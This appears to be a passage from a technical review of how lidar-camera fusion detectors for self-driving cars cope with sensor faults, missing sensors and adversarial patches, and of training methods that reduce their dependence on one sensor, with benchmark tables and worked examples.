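Sensors also fail when nobody is attacking them. Mud covers a lens, a cable comes loose, or fog scatters the lidar's laser light. A fused detector that fails when a camera stops working is unlikely to withstand an attacker who controls that camera, so these failures are an easy first test of single-source robustness. Researchers can simulate them by corrupting public recordings in software.

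### How researchers simulate a failing sensor

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces seven faults known from real driving systems. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 faults at five levels of severity. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ten faults at three levels. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses 16, including six in which the camera and the lidar fail in different ways at once. The table shows how the benchmarks create some of these faults.

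| Fault | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Reduce the lidar's range and the images' clarity to match a visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres | Beemelmanns and colleagues |
| Lost lidar beams | Keep 16, 8 or 4 of the 32 beams | Beemelmanns and colleagues |
| Lidar blind to an object | Delete all points on an object, with a probability of one half | Yu and colleagues |
| Failed cameras | Remove the images from 2, 4 or 5 of the six cameras | Liu, Zhao and colleagues |
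| Dirty lens | Photograph mud on a clear film and paste the spots onto the images | Yu and colleagues |
| Misalignment | Rotate one sensor's data relative to the other's by 1, 2 or 3 degrees in some frames | Beemelmanns and colleagues |
| Delay | Repeat an old frame in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases | Beemelmanns and colleagues |

All four benchmarks compare a detector's score on damaged data with its score on clean data. For a fault $c$ with three levels of severity $s$, Beemelmanns and colleagues calculate

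$$RA_c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{M_{c,s}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $M$ is the detector's score. A result of 0.8 means that the detector keeps 80% of its clean score.

The choice of $M$ makes a large difference. *MultiCorrupt* and *MSC-Bench* use the nuScenes detection score (NDS) instead of mAP. NDS includes errors in position, size and motion, but only for objects that the detector found, so missed objects lower NDS less than they lower mAP. When Yu and colleagues limited the lidar to a 120-degree arc, the feature-level detector TransFusion lost 70% of its mAP but only 35% of its NDS.

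### What the benchmarks agree on

The average scores vary greatly between benchmarks, even for the same detector. The table shows the share of the clean score that two feature-level detectors kept on nuScenes recordings.

| Benchmark | Score used | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | mAP | 79% | – |
| Dong and colleagues | mAP | 88% | 89% |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues | NDS | 82% | 83% |
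| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | NDS | 60% | 55% |

These averages weight every fault on a list equally, however rarely it occurs on the road, so they don't predict how much accuracy a vehicle would lose in use. Faults with the same name can also differ in difficulty. With misalignment, BEVFusion's mAP fell only from 68.5 to 68.4 on a 100-point scale in the tests by Dong and colleagues, but its NDS fell by 29% in *MultiCorrupt*. Dong and colleagues disturbed the calibration between the sensors, while Beemelmanns and colleagues describe disturbing the lidar data, which could shift the positions of the objects in it.

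Despite these differences, serious lidar faults do far more harm than camera faults in the benchmarks. In *MultiCorrupt*, BEVFusion kept 97% of its NDS when cameras dropped out and 68% when the lidar lost beams. DeepInteraction depended most on its cameras, keeping only 84% when they dropped out. This fits the attacks described earlier, in which altering the camera data alone almost stopped DeepInteraction from detecting a traffic cone.

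Two tests by Yu and colleagues show how little a working camera can contribute when lidar data is missing. In the first, they limited the lidar to a 120-degree arc while the cameras still covered the whole surroundings. TransFusion kept only 30% of its mAP, about the same as the lidar-only detector CenterPoint, which kept 27%. In the second, they deleted the lidar points on about half of the objects but left the camera images intact. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 34.6, which suggests that it missed most of those objects.

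Fusion helps more when a sensor is noisy but still working. Dong and colleagues found that random errors in the lidar points cut the mAP of CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, by 23% and that of BEVFusion, a fused detector, by 11%. But a fault that affects both sensors can remove this advantage. In simulated snow on KITTI, the fused detector Focals Conv scored 34.8 for cars and the lidar-only SECOND scored 52.3, although Focals Conv was better on clean data. On nuScenes, the fused detectors TransFusion and BEVFusion still beat the lidar-only detectors in snow, but FUTR3D, also fused, fell behind CenterPoint. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on nuScenes, which includes rain, prepares detectors for bad weather.

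The combined faults in *MSC-Bench* also suggest some redundancy between sensors. Lost cameras and missing lidar echoes each had little effect alone, but together they substantially reduced performance. We would expect this if each sensor can partly make up for a mild fault in the other.

Dong and colleagues found a strong link between detectors' accuracy and their robustness, while Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not. This apparent disagreement probably arises partly because Dong and colleagues compared scores on clean data with scores on damaged data, whereas Liu, Zhao and colleagues looked at the share of the clean score that remained. A detector with a much higher clean score can lose a larger share of it and still score higher on damaged data.

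Researchers still use these tests. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the 27 faults of Dong and colleagues, and *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses *MultiCorrupt*. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) extends the approach to road mapping and tests 13 combinations of camera and lidar faults. Progress on the older tests can be modest. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports a detector that keeps about 90% of its mAP under the faults of Dong and colleagues, compared with 89% for BEVFusion.

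### Removing a whole sensor

Removing a sensor completely is the clearest way to measure how much a detector depends on it. When Yu and colleagues removed every lidar point, all three fused detectors they tested scored zero, although every camera was still working. DETR3D, a camera-only detector, scored 34.9 on the same dataset.

The next table gives mAP on nuScenes for detectors designed to keep working when a sensor is missing. The scores come from *Cross Modal Transformer* (CMT; Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), *MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023). "Dropout" means that the researchers sometimes withheld one sensor's data during training. The last two columns give the share of clean mAP lost, calculated from the published scores.

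| Detector and training | Both sensors | No cameras | No lidar | Loss without cameras | Loss without lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, ordinary | 68.5 | 61.8 | 0.5 | 10% | 99% |
| CMT, ordinary | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 30% | 100% |
| MetaBEV, ordinary | 67.4 | 62.4 | 2.9 | 7% | 96% |
| BEVFusion, dropout | 68 | 63 | 32 | 7% | 53% |
| CMT, dropout | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 | 12% | 46% |
| MetaBEV, dropout | 68.0 | 63.6 | 39.0 | 6% | 43% |
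| UniBEV, dropout | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 | 9% | 45% |

With ordinary training, BEVFusion's mAP fell about ten times as much when it lost the lidar as when it lost all six cameras. CMT's fell about 3.4 times as much. Both detectors were useless without lidar, but CMT also relied heavily on its cameras.

The imbalance depends on the task as well as the network. Ge and colleagues also tested BEVFusion on mapping features such as lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, scored by how well the predicted and true areas overlap. The score fell from 62.7 to 4.1 without cameras and to 36.7 without lidar. A vehicle that loses its cameras might still detect most cars but be unable to locate its lane.

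### How a network can accept a missing stream

Some fusion networks can't run without one of their inputs. TransFusion uses lidar features to select candidate object locations, so without lidar it has none to process. BEVFusion joins a camera grid to a lidar grid, and the next layers require both. If one is missing, researchers have to replace it with zeros, an input those layers don't receive in ordinary training.

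CMT avoids this by converting both sensors' data into a list of tokens. Each token is a set of numbers that describes a small part of an image or of the lidar grid and its possible position in space. The network starts with many candidate object positions and, for each one, collects information from the tokens that seem relevant. If the lidar fails, the network runs the same calculation on a shorter list.

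MetaBEV starts with a learned grid of the ground. Each cell collects camera features, lidar features or both through separate layers for each sensor, so the network can skip a missing sensor instead of processing zeros.

UniBEV takes a weighted average of the camera features $F_C$ and the lidar features $F_L$:

$$F = \alpha_C F_C + \alpha_L F_L, \qquad \alpha_C + \alpha_L = 1$$

Each feature channel has its own pair of weights. Suppose the camera weight $\alpha_C$ is 0.4 for one channel. If the lidar fails, UniBEV raises this weight to 1, so the next layers receive camera features at full strength. Replacing the lidar features with zeros and keeping the camera weight at 0.4 would shrink the result to 40% of the camera value.

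The weighted average helped only a little. Wang, Caesar and colleagues also built a version of UniBEV that joins the two sets of features and substitutes zeros for those of a missing sensor. With the same training, this version scored 34.4 without lidar, compared with 35.0 for the weighted average.

### Modality dropout

A network that can run without one sensor must still learn to detect objects from the other, as CMT's score of zero without lidar shows. In **modality dropout**, engineers withhold one sensor's data in randomly chosen training steps. Ge and colleagues trained MetaBEV in equal shares on cameras alone, lidar alone and both together. Wang, Caesar and colleagues used both sensors half the time and each one alone a quarter of the time.

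Training with dropout raised CMT's score without lidar from 0.0 to 38.3 and MetaBEV's from 2.9 to 39.0. Yan and colleagues also applied dropout to BEVFusion, which then scored 32 without lidar, although it was not designed to handle missing sensors. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training, and a smaller part comes from the network's design.

Training on one sensor alone matters more for the camera than for the lidar. When Wang, Caesar and colleagues withheld only the cameras during dropout, UniBEV never trained on images alone, and its camera-only mAP was 3.0. When they withheld only the lidar, UniBEV never trained on lidar alone but still reached a lidar-only mAP of 45.5. They suggest that joint training mainly develops the features of the more informative sensor.

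Yu and colleagues reasonably propose that a fused model that loses one sensor should do no worse than a model built for the other sensor alone. CMT with dropout nearly meets this standard, scoring 38.3 on cameras alone and 61.7 on lidar alone, compared with 40.6 and 62.4 for versions trained for a single sensor. UniBEV came similarly close. Most of the gap between camera and lidar scores that remains after dropout therefore comes from the difficulty of locating objects in three dimensions with ordinary cameras, rather than from a failure to use the images.

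With dropout, detection mAP on clean data rose from 69.1 to 70.3 for CMT and from 67.4 to 68.0 for MetaBEV. MetaBEV's gain may partly reflect extra training, because Ge and colleagues added the dropout stage to an already trained model. Dropout lowered MetaBEV's mapping score with both sensors from 70.4 to 68.5, or to 69.2 after a longer dropout stage. Unbalanced dropout can also lower detection accuracy. UniBEV's mAP with both sensors was 64.2 when dropout withheld each sensor equally often, but 60.8 when it withheld only the cameras.

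Later detectors build on the same idea. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes one trained with a dropout probability of 0.15. It loses 15% of its mAP without cameras and 33% without lidar, a smaller imbalance than in any row of the table. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) adds separate camera, lidar and joint decoders and chooses one for each candidate object. *SARFusion* (2026) makes a similar choice but also estimates how reliable each sensor is in the scene as a whole. These methods could protect against an attacker only if the network recognised the false data as unreliable, and training with missing data doesn't necessarily teach it to do that.

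### Average loss and worst-case loss

These benchmarks estimate the average drop in detector performance from faults that aren't chosen to exploit the detector's weaknesses. An attacker looks for the input that does the most damage, and a random test is very unlikely to include it.

In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the same detectors on nuScenes images with 12 ordinary corruptions and with optimised patches digitally placed on the objects. The percentages give the size of each patch relative to the box around the object, and the scores are mAP. The lidar data were intact throughout.

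| Change to the camera images | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| Random noise | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Zoom blur, the most harmful ordinary corruption | 65.5 | 61.9 |
| One pattern for each class of object, 10% | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| A separate pattern for each object, 1% | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| A separate pattern for each object, 10% | 46.5 | 29.1 |

BEVFusion scored 61.8 with no cameras, almost the same as under the worst ordinary corruption. With the largest patches it scored 29.1, less than half its score without cameras. Even patches covering 1% of each object's box lowered its score below 61.8, because the network kept using the patched images.

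The attacker in the last two rows was unrealistically powerful. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had full knowledge of the networks and computed a new pattern for every object in every frame. Using one pattern for a whole class did much less harm. In a more realistic version, patches that stayed fixed to the objects throughout a scene reduced BEVFusion's NDS from 71.4 to 60.7 at the 10% size, which is still below the 67.5 that Ge and colleagues measured without cameras. For TransFusion, the patches did only slightly more harm than removing the cameras.

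The detector that scores best on a corruption benchmark also won't necessarily be the best at resisting attacks. The camera-only detector BEVFormer had a higher mAP than DETR3D under 11 of the 12 ordinary corruptions, but a lower mAP at every adversarial patch size tested when each object had its own patch pattern. When all objects of a class shared one pattern, BEVFormer was ahead again, perhaps because it also uses earlier frames.

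A false signal is harder to handle than a blank one partly because the vehicle may not detect that anything is wrong. UniBEV gives the camera full weight when the lidar is absent, but an attacked lidar still sends data. The weights are fixed after training and don't depend on the content of that data, so false lidar features count as much as genuine ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with three inputs, the fused models kept using the attacked input and did far worse than models built without it.

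Yu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem with mud on the lens, which usually reduced accuracy more than losing one camera completely. They conclude that networks handle a black image better than a dirty one, but their evidence is weak. Every detector did worse with five cameras missing than with dirty lenses, so the comparison depends on how many cameras have mud on them.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues did not test CMT, MetaBEV or UniBEV, so their results can't show whether training with missing sensors also limits the harm from false data.

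## Studies of why fusion networks come to depend on one sensor

The gains from modality dropout showed that ordinary training can leave useful information in the camera images unused. A trained network has **modality imbalance** when it relies more on one sensor than on the others. Some imbalance is reasonable, because the sensors aren't equally informative. Research on its causes concentrates on the extra imbalance that training adds, and mostly uses video, sound or text rather than driving data.

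### How a strong branch slows a weak one

A network learns by gradient descent, in which software adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch of examples to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) analyzed how this affects a network whose two branches meet just before the output. They studied sound and video, but the same algebra applies to a camera and a lidar.

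Let $\varphi_C$ and $\varphi_L$ be the features from the two branches, and $W_C$ and $W_L$ the weights that the last layer gives them. The output is

$$f = W_C\,\varphi_C + W_L\,\varphi_L + b$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$, and the last term is 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 for the others. This error signal multiplies every update to both branches, and it is the only part of the camera's update that depends on the lidar. Once the lidar features push the correct class's probability close to 1, the signal is close to zero for the camera branch too, however poor its features still are.

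Suppose a toy detector only has to report that an object is present, and every training example contains one. Its output is $z = w_L x_L + w_C x_C$, and its confidence is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The lidar feature $x_L$ is always 2, the camera feature $x_C$ is always 1, and both weights start at zero. Each training step adds $\eta(1-p)x_i$ to weight $w_i$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, so the lidar term $w_L x_L$ grows four times as fast as the camera term $w_C x_C$.

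| | Lidar's share of $z$ | Camera's share of $z$ | Confidence | Error signal, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After joint training | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Confidence now falls only to 0.96 if the camera fails, but to 0.69 if the lidar fails. The camera could have reached 0.98 by itself with five times as many training steps, but joint training has already reduced the error signal to 1/28 of its original size.

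Real detectors exchange features in many layers and also learn to position boxes, so the derivation explains why they tend to depend on one sensor but can't predict how strongly. Peng and colleagues got only slight gains from correcting the imbalance in two networks whose branches interact before the final fusion. They interpret this as a sign that the interaction already reduces the imbalance.

### Joint networks that do worse than one input

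Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that adding another type of input can make a network less accurate. They trained networks to recognise 400 kinds of human action in about 240,000 videos, using colour images, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames.

| Inputs | Accuracy, joint network | Accuracy, best single input |
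|---|---|---|
| Images and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (images) |
| Images and flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (images) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (images) |

A joint network can always match the best single input by giving the others zero weight, so the fault lies in training. Wang, Tran and Feiszli blame overfitting, which means learning patterns that hold only in the training data. The network with images and sound had nearly twice as many parameters as the one with images alone. It made fewer errors on the training videos and more on new ones. They measure the problem with a ratio,

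$$\text{OGR} = \left|\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta G}\right|$$

where $\Delta G$ is the fall in loss on new data over some period of training, and $\Delta O$ is the growth of the gap between that loss and the training loss. Inputs overfit at different speeds, so one training schedule can't suit them all.

Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, adds a separate loss for each input and gives more weight to those that generalise well. It raised accuracy with images and sound to 74.7%, or 75.8% when the researchers recalculated the weights during training. With fixed weights, the separate loss for sound got only 0.014, compared with 0.630 for images.

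On a dataset of sound events, joint training did beat training on either input alone, just as fused driving detectors usually beat lidar-only ones on clean data. But a joint network can perform better overall and still contain weak branches. On VGGSound, another video dataset, Peng and colleagues' joint network scored 49.1%, compared with 44.3% for sound alone, yet each branch inside it performed worse than the same branch trained by itself.

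### Measuring how much a network uses each input

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that networks come to rely on whichever input they learn from fastest. Their networks have two branches, each with its own output and its own loss, that exchange information in several layers. To measure reliance, they replace the information one branch receives from the other with its average over the training data. The **conditional utilisation rate** of input 1, given input 0, is the share of accuracy that branch 0 then loses:

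$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0) - A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

Here $A(f_0)$ is the branch's accuracy with both inputs, and $A(f_0')$ is its accuracy with only its own input. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the rate is 0.25.

The example closest to driving is a network that recognises hand gestures from colour and depth video. The rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour, so the colour branch depended on the depth data but the depth branch hardly used colour.

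Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement on many models in three tasks. When both branches received the same input, individual models still relied more on one branch, but there was no overall preference for either branch across models. When the inputs differed, the models consistently relied more on the same branch, which suggests that differences between the inputs contribute to the imbalance, as does chance.

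The input a network learns from fastest isn't always the most reliable. In one task, each example paired a grey image of a digit with a coloured one. The colour nearly determined the digit in the training data but not in the test data. A network using only the grey images scored 99%, while one using both scored 45%. Training that sped up learning from the neglected input raised the two-input network's score to 91%. The same method helped much less on more natural data, adding 1.3 percentage points for 3D objects and about half a point for gestures, which is within the variation between runs.

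### Competition from the first training step

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that joint training can fail in this way for a simplified network that passes each of two inputs through one layer of artificial neurons and adds the results. Each class has a recognisable feature in both inputs, but input $r$ is uninformative in a small share $\mu_r$ of cases.

A network trained on input $r$ alone ends up with an error rate of about $\mu_r$. A joint network makes no errors on its training data, but for each class it learns the feature from only one input. If input $r$ wins this competition with probability $p_r$, the joint network's error rate on new data is approximately

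$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$$

Suppose the lidar is uninformative in 2% of cases and the camera in 6%, and a network trained on both learns to rely on the lidar for three-quarters of the classes and on the camera for the rest. It then errs in about 3% of cases, more often than a network using only the lidar.

A network's random starting weights partly determine which sensor it comes to depend on, because early in training a feature grows faster as it gets stronger. Suppose two features start with strengths of 0.011 and 0.010, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its strength. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached about 0.1. The loss then falls, and the second feature stops improving. Even a much weaker input therefore has some chance of becoming the one the network relies on.

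Huang and colleagues found matching behaviour in a network that classified products from pictures and text. After joint training, the accuracy of its picture branch dropped to zero for some classes. The theorem assumes random starting weights, so it doesn't cover detectors with pretrained branches. But it implies that two copies of one design could rely on different sensors for the same class of object, and nobody would notice this from their overall accuracy.

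### Slowing down the stronger branch

Peng and colleagues' remedy compares how confident each branch is in the correct answer. If $\rho$ is the stronger branch's confidence divided by the weaker one's, they multiply the stronger branch's updates by

$$k = 1 - \tanh(\alpha\rho)$$

and leave the weaker branch's updates alone. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a lidar branch twice as confident as the camera branch, the lidar's updates shrink to 24% of their normal size. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) explains that this slows the whole training process, which gives the weaker branch more time to learn.

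Peng and colleagues also add random noise to the updates, because smaller updates contain less of the natural randomness that helps networks generalise. On a task of recognising emotions in short clips of actors speaking, the full method raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.9%. Noise alone reached 60.2%, and balancing alone reached 59.0%. Noise could therefore account for most of the improvement, which makes that part poor evidence that imbalance was the problem. On VGGSound the full method added only 1.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that the branches still did worse than networks trained on one input, and suggest that a full solution may need different designs.

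### Imbalance in driving detectors

Most recent work on driving finds that fusion networks rely too much on lidar and changes the design to correct this. *CCF* (2026) studies detectors in which the camera and lidar branches each propose candidate objects. It finds that training makes too little use of the camera's candidates when setting them up, correcting them and merging them. *Fusion4CA* (2026) adds a separate training signal for the camera branch of BEVFusion. In terms of the derivation above, the camera branch then still has an error signal after the lidar has reduced the shared loss. *LiteFusion* (2025) goes further and builds the detector around the camera, with lidar as an aid.

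In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) measure how much each prediction relies on each sensor. They run the network normally and record what fraction of its input each unit passes on. They then fix these fractions, which makes the network linear, and run each sensor's data through it separately. The sensors' contributions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the original output. They tested the method on nuScenes with camera–radar, camera–lidar and three-sensor models.

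This accounting can miss a sensor's influence. Suppose a unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, and the camera contributes 3 and the radar −4. The method then records zero for both sensors, although the radar's contribution caused the zero output. The fixed fractions are also specific to one scene, and an attack would change them.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues instead estimate how much a network should rely on each sensor. They used the objects found by camera-only and lidar-only detectors to map each sensor's expected reliability by distance, direction and density of lidar points. Using the map to weight the features of four existing fused detectors raised their mAP by as much as 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. Unlike learned fusion weights, the map can be inspected before a vehicle goes on the road. But it describes reliability in ordinary driving. The weights also depend on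 the point density in live lidar data, so an attacker who added or removed points could alter them.

### Why reliance and vulnerability differ

A sensor that a fusion network relies on heavily is a valuable target for attackers. But leaving the less-used sensor unprotected isn't necessarily safe, since camera patches defeated models that relied mainly on lidar.

Removing a sensor shows how much accuracy depends on its genuine data. Sensitivity is how far the output moves when the data change slightly. Damage under optimised attack is the worst result an attacker can cause within some limit. The same sensors can rank differently on these three measures.

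Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, relate them for networks that add two branches before the output. For each input $i$, let $\zeta_i$ be the margin by which its features favour the correct class over the runner-up, $c_i$ the weight the network gives that margin, and $\tau_i$ the fastest rate at which the margin can change with the data. Leaving out a constant term, an attack on input 1 alone can't change the answer if it is smaller than

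$$\frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2}{c_1\tau_1}$$

The numerator is the same whichever input the attacker chooses, so the product $c_i\tau_i$ determines which has the weaker guarantee. Here is an invented example:

| | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, $c$ | 3 | 1 |
| Margin, $\zeta$ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Contribution, $c\zeta$ | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity, $\tau$ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Size of change always tolerated | 10 | 3 |

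When sensors are removed to test reliance, this network appears to rely on lidar, which supplies 4.5 of the total of 6. However, the network is much less protected against an attack on the camera than against its removal. Removing the camera only reduces its contribution from 1.5 to 0, but an attacker may be able to push that contribution below −4.5 and reverse the decision. This would explain why optimised patches could harm BEVFusion more than the loss of all its cameras.

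Yang, Wei and colleagues tested networks that classified videos by picture and sound. They tested the same networks with an input removed and, separately, under attack. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Intact | No picture | No sound | Picture attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 11.0 |
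| Peng and colleagues' balancing | 65.1 | 46.3 | 20.7 | 62.4 | 11.6 |
| Gradient-Blending | 70.4 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 15.7 |
| Yang, Wei and colleagues' method | 75.8 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 32.7 |

With Gradient-Blending, the network did almost as well without sound as without the picture, so its reliance on the two was nearly even. But attacking the sound still cut accuracy to 15.7%. The last method enlarges the weaker input's margin and then adjusts the weights. Its network did slightly better without sound than without the picture, yet attacking the sound still did far more damage than attacking the picture. The attacks had the same numerical size for both inputs, but that doesn't necessarily mean equal effort, so comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row.

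Balancing can reduce robustness. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, Gradient-Blending raised ordinary accuracy from 74.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy under an attack on both inputs fell from 43.1% to 20.5%. On the other two datasets, it improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Training the weak branch better adds to the total margin, but the network may also give that branch more weight, which helps an attacker if its input is easy to manipulate.

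These direct comparisons don't use driving data, and driving studies tend to measure one quantity at a time. Zhou and colleagues didn't use optimised attacks in their radar tests, so their results are better evidence of low reliance on radar than of safety from radar attacks. *ATLAS* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison on driving data by simulating both missing and false lidar points in Waymo recordings, with lidar-only and camera–lidar detectors. The detectors that were more accurate on clean data could partly recover from missing points, but they were often more vulnerable to false ones.

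## Trials of training against a corrupted sensor

If ordinary training leaves a network too dependent on one sensor, the simplest remedy is to corrupt one sensor at a time during training, so that the network learns to rely on the others. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, worked out why this is necessary and tried it on an object detector for driving.

### Why perfect accuracy on clean data isn't enough

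Kim and Ghosh's aim is single-source robustness. They begin with a linear model of two sensors that each measure something of their own and something they share. The correct output is

$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$$

where only the camera measures $z_1$, only the lidar measures $z_2$, and both measure $z_3$. The model can take $z_3$ from either sensor. It gives weight $g_1$ to the camera's copy and $g_2$ to the lidar's, and every split with $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ gives perfect answers on clean data. Training on clean data therefore has no reason to prefer a safe split to a dangerous one.

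Suppose $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 3$ and $\beta_3 = 4$, and every value from a noisy sensor contains independent noise with variance 1. The expected squared error is $\beta_1^2 + g_1^2$ when the camera is noisy and $\beta_2^2 + g_2^2$ when the lidar is noisy.

| Weights on the shared information (camera, lidar) | Error, clean data | Error, noisy camera | Error, noisy lidar | Error, both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
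| 0 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The usual way to train for noise is to add it to all the inputs at once. In this example, that leads to the equal split, which has the lowest error when both sensors are noisy but leaves the lidar as a weak point. Kim and Ghosh instead minimise the loss for the worst single sensor:

$$L_{\max} = \max_i\; L\big(y,\, f(x_i + \epsilon_i,\, x_{-i})\big)$$

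Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in input $i$, and $x_{-i}$ stands for the other inputs, which stay clean. This training leads to the result in the last row, where the model takes more of the shared information from the camera because it already depends on the lidar for $z_2$.

### Noise training on a driving detector

In a deep network, nobody knows which parameters handle the shared information, so Kim and Ghosh train the whole network. Every second training step uses clean data to preserve ordinary accuracy. In the other steps, the program makes one copy of the data with noise added to the camera input and another with noise added to the lidar input, runs the network on both, and learns only from the copy with the larger loss. A version that needs less computation alternates between the two sensors without checking which gives the larger loss.

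They tested both on AVOD, the camera-lidar detector that Park and colleagues later attacked, using 3,769 KITTI frames. The image noise was severe, with a standard deviation of about 191 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The lidar noise moved points by about 15 centimetres along each axis. The table gives average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, for cars rated moderately difficult to detect.

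| Training | Clean data | Worst result with one noisy sensor | Gap between the two sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.7 | 41.8 | 22.4 |
| Both sensors noisy at once | 66.7 | 52.7 | 12.7 |
| One noisy sensor, learning from the worse case | 67.1 | 62.1 | 3.4 |
| One noisy sensor, alternating | 67.6 | 57.6 | 8.7 |

As in the linear example, training for the worst single sensor was better than adding noise to both. Accuracy on clean data fell by less than half a point for easy and hard cars, but by 5.6 points for cars of moderate difficulty. Kim and Ghosh's statement that the training preserved this accuracy is therefore nearly true only for easy and hard cars.

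They also designed a fusion layer that learns which camera and lidar features to mix, instead of averaging them in fixed pairs. With ordinary training, this layer raised the worst result from 41.8 to 54.0. Training it with the new loss raised the worst result to 60.4, slightly lower than when the new loss was used with the original layer.

Random noise is a much milder test than an attack. Suppose a linear model adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with weight $w$, and every value changes by $\epsilon$. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by $\sqrt{10{,}000}\,\epsilon w$, or $100\,\epsilon w$. An attacker who chooses every sign can shift it by $10{,}000\,\epsilon w$, a hundred times as much. This helps explain why Kim and Ghosh's two remedies gave AVOD little protection against Park and colleagues' optimised image changes, which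 still hid objects from it.

### Learning to spot the input that disagrees

Yang and colleagues, whose three-input models failed when an attacker altered any one input, also designed a defence. They left the feature extractors unchanged and added an **odd-one-out network** that compares the features from all $k$ inputs. It outputs $k+1$ probabilities, one for each input being the altered one and one for all of them being clean.

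They also replaced the fusion step with $k+1$ small networks. Network $e_i$ combines the features from every input except $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ uses them all. If $o_i$ are the probabilities from the odd-one-out network, the fused result is

$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i(z)$$

Suppose the odd-one-out network gives a probability of 0.92 that an attacker has altered the camera image. Then 92% of the weight goes to a network that never receives the image. The networks that share the other 8% use the image, so the attack can still have some effect.

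During training, the researchers attack each input in turn. Because they know which input they altered, they can also train the odd-one-out network with the correct labels. The next table compares the defence with earlier ones on KITTI, using average precision for cars. Yang and colleagues adapted the earlier methods to their own network and trained them on attacked data. "Gating" means learning to scale each input's features up or down before fusion.

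| Model | Clean | Camera image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, joined features | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Kim and Ghosh's method, adapted | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Gating | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model built without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The odd-one-out defence came within 3 to 6 points of a model that never used the attacked input, and it lost about 3 points on clean data. The adaptation of Kim and Ghosh's method lost 22 points on clean data and did worse than no defence when the attack was on the camera image. At least in this network, training on attacked data is therefore not enough by itself, and the fusion step also needs a way to exclude an input.

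The other two tasks did not involve driving. In one, the models recognised actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound. An attack on any one input cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 30.2% to zero, while the defended model scored 31.4% on clean data and between 16.8% and 22.1% under attack. In the other, the models judged whether film reviewers were positive or negative from video, sound and text. Replacing one word per sentence cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 79.8% to 39.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The defended model's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 66.1%.

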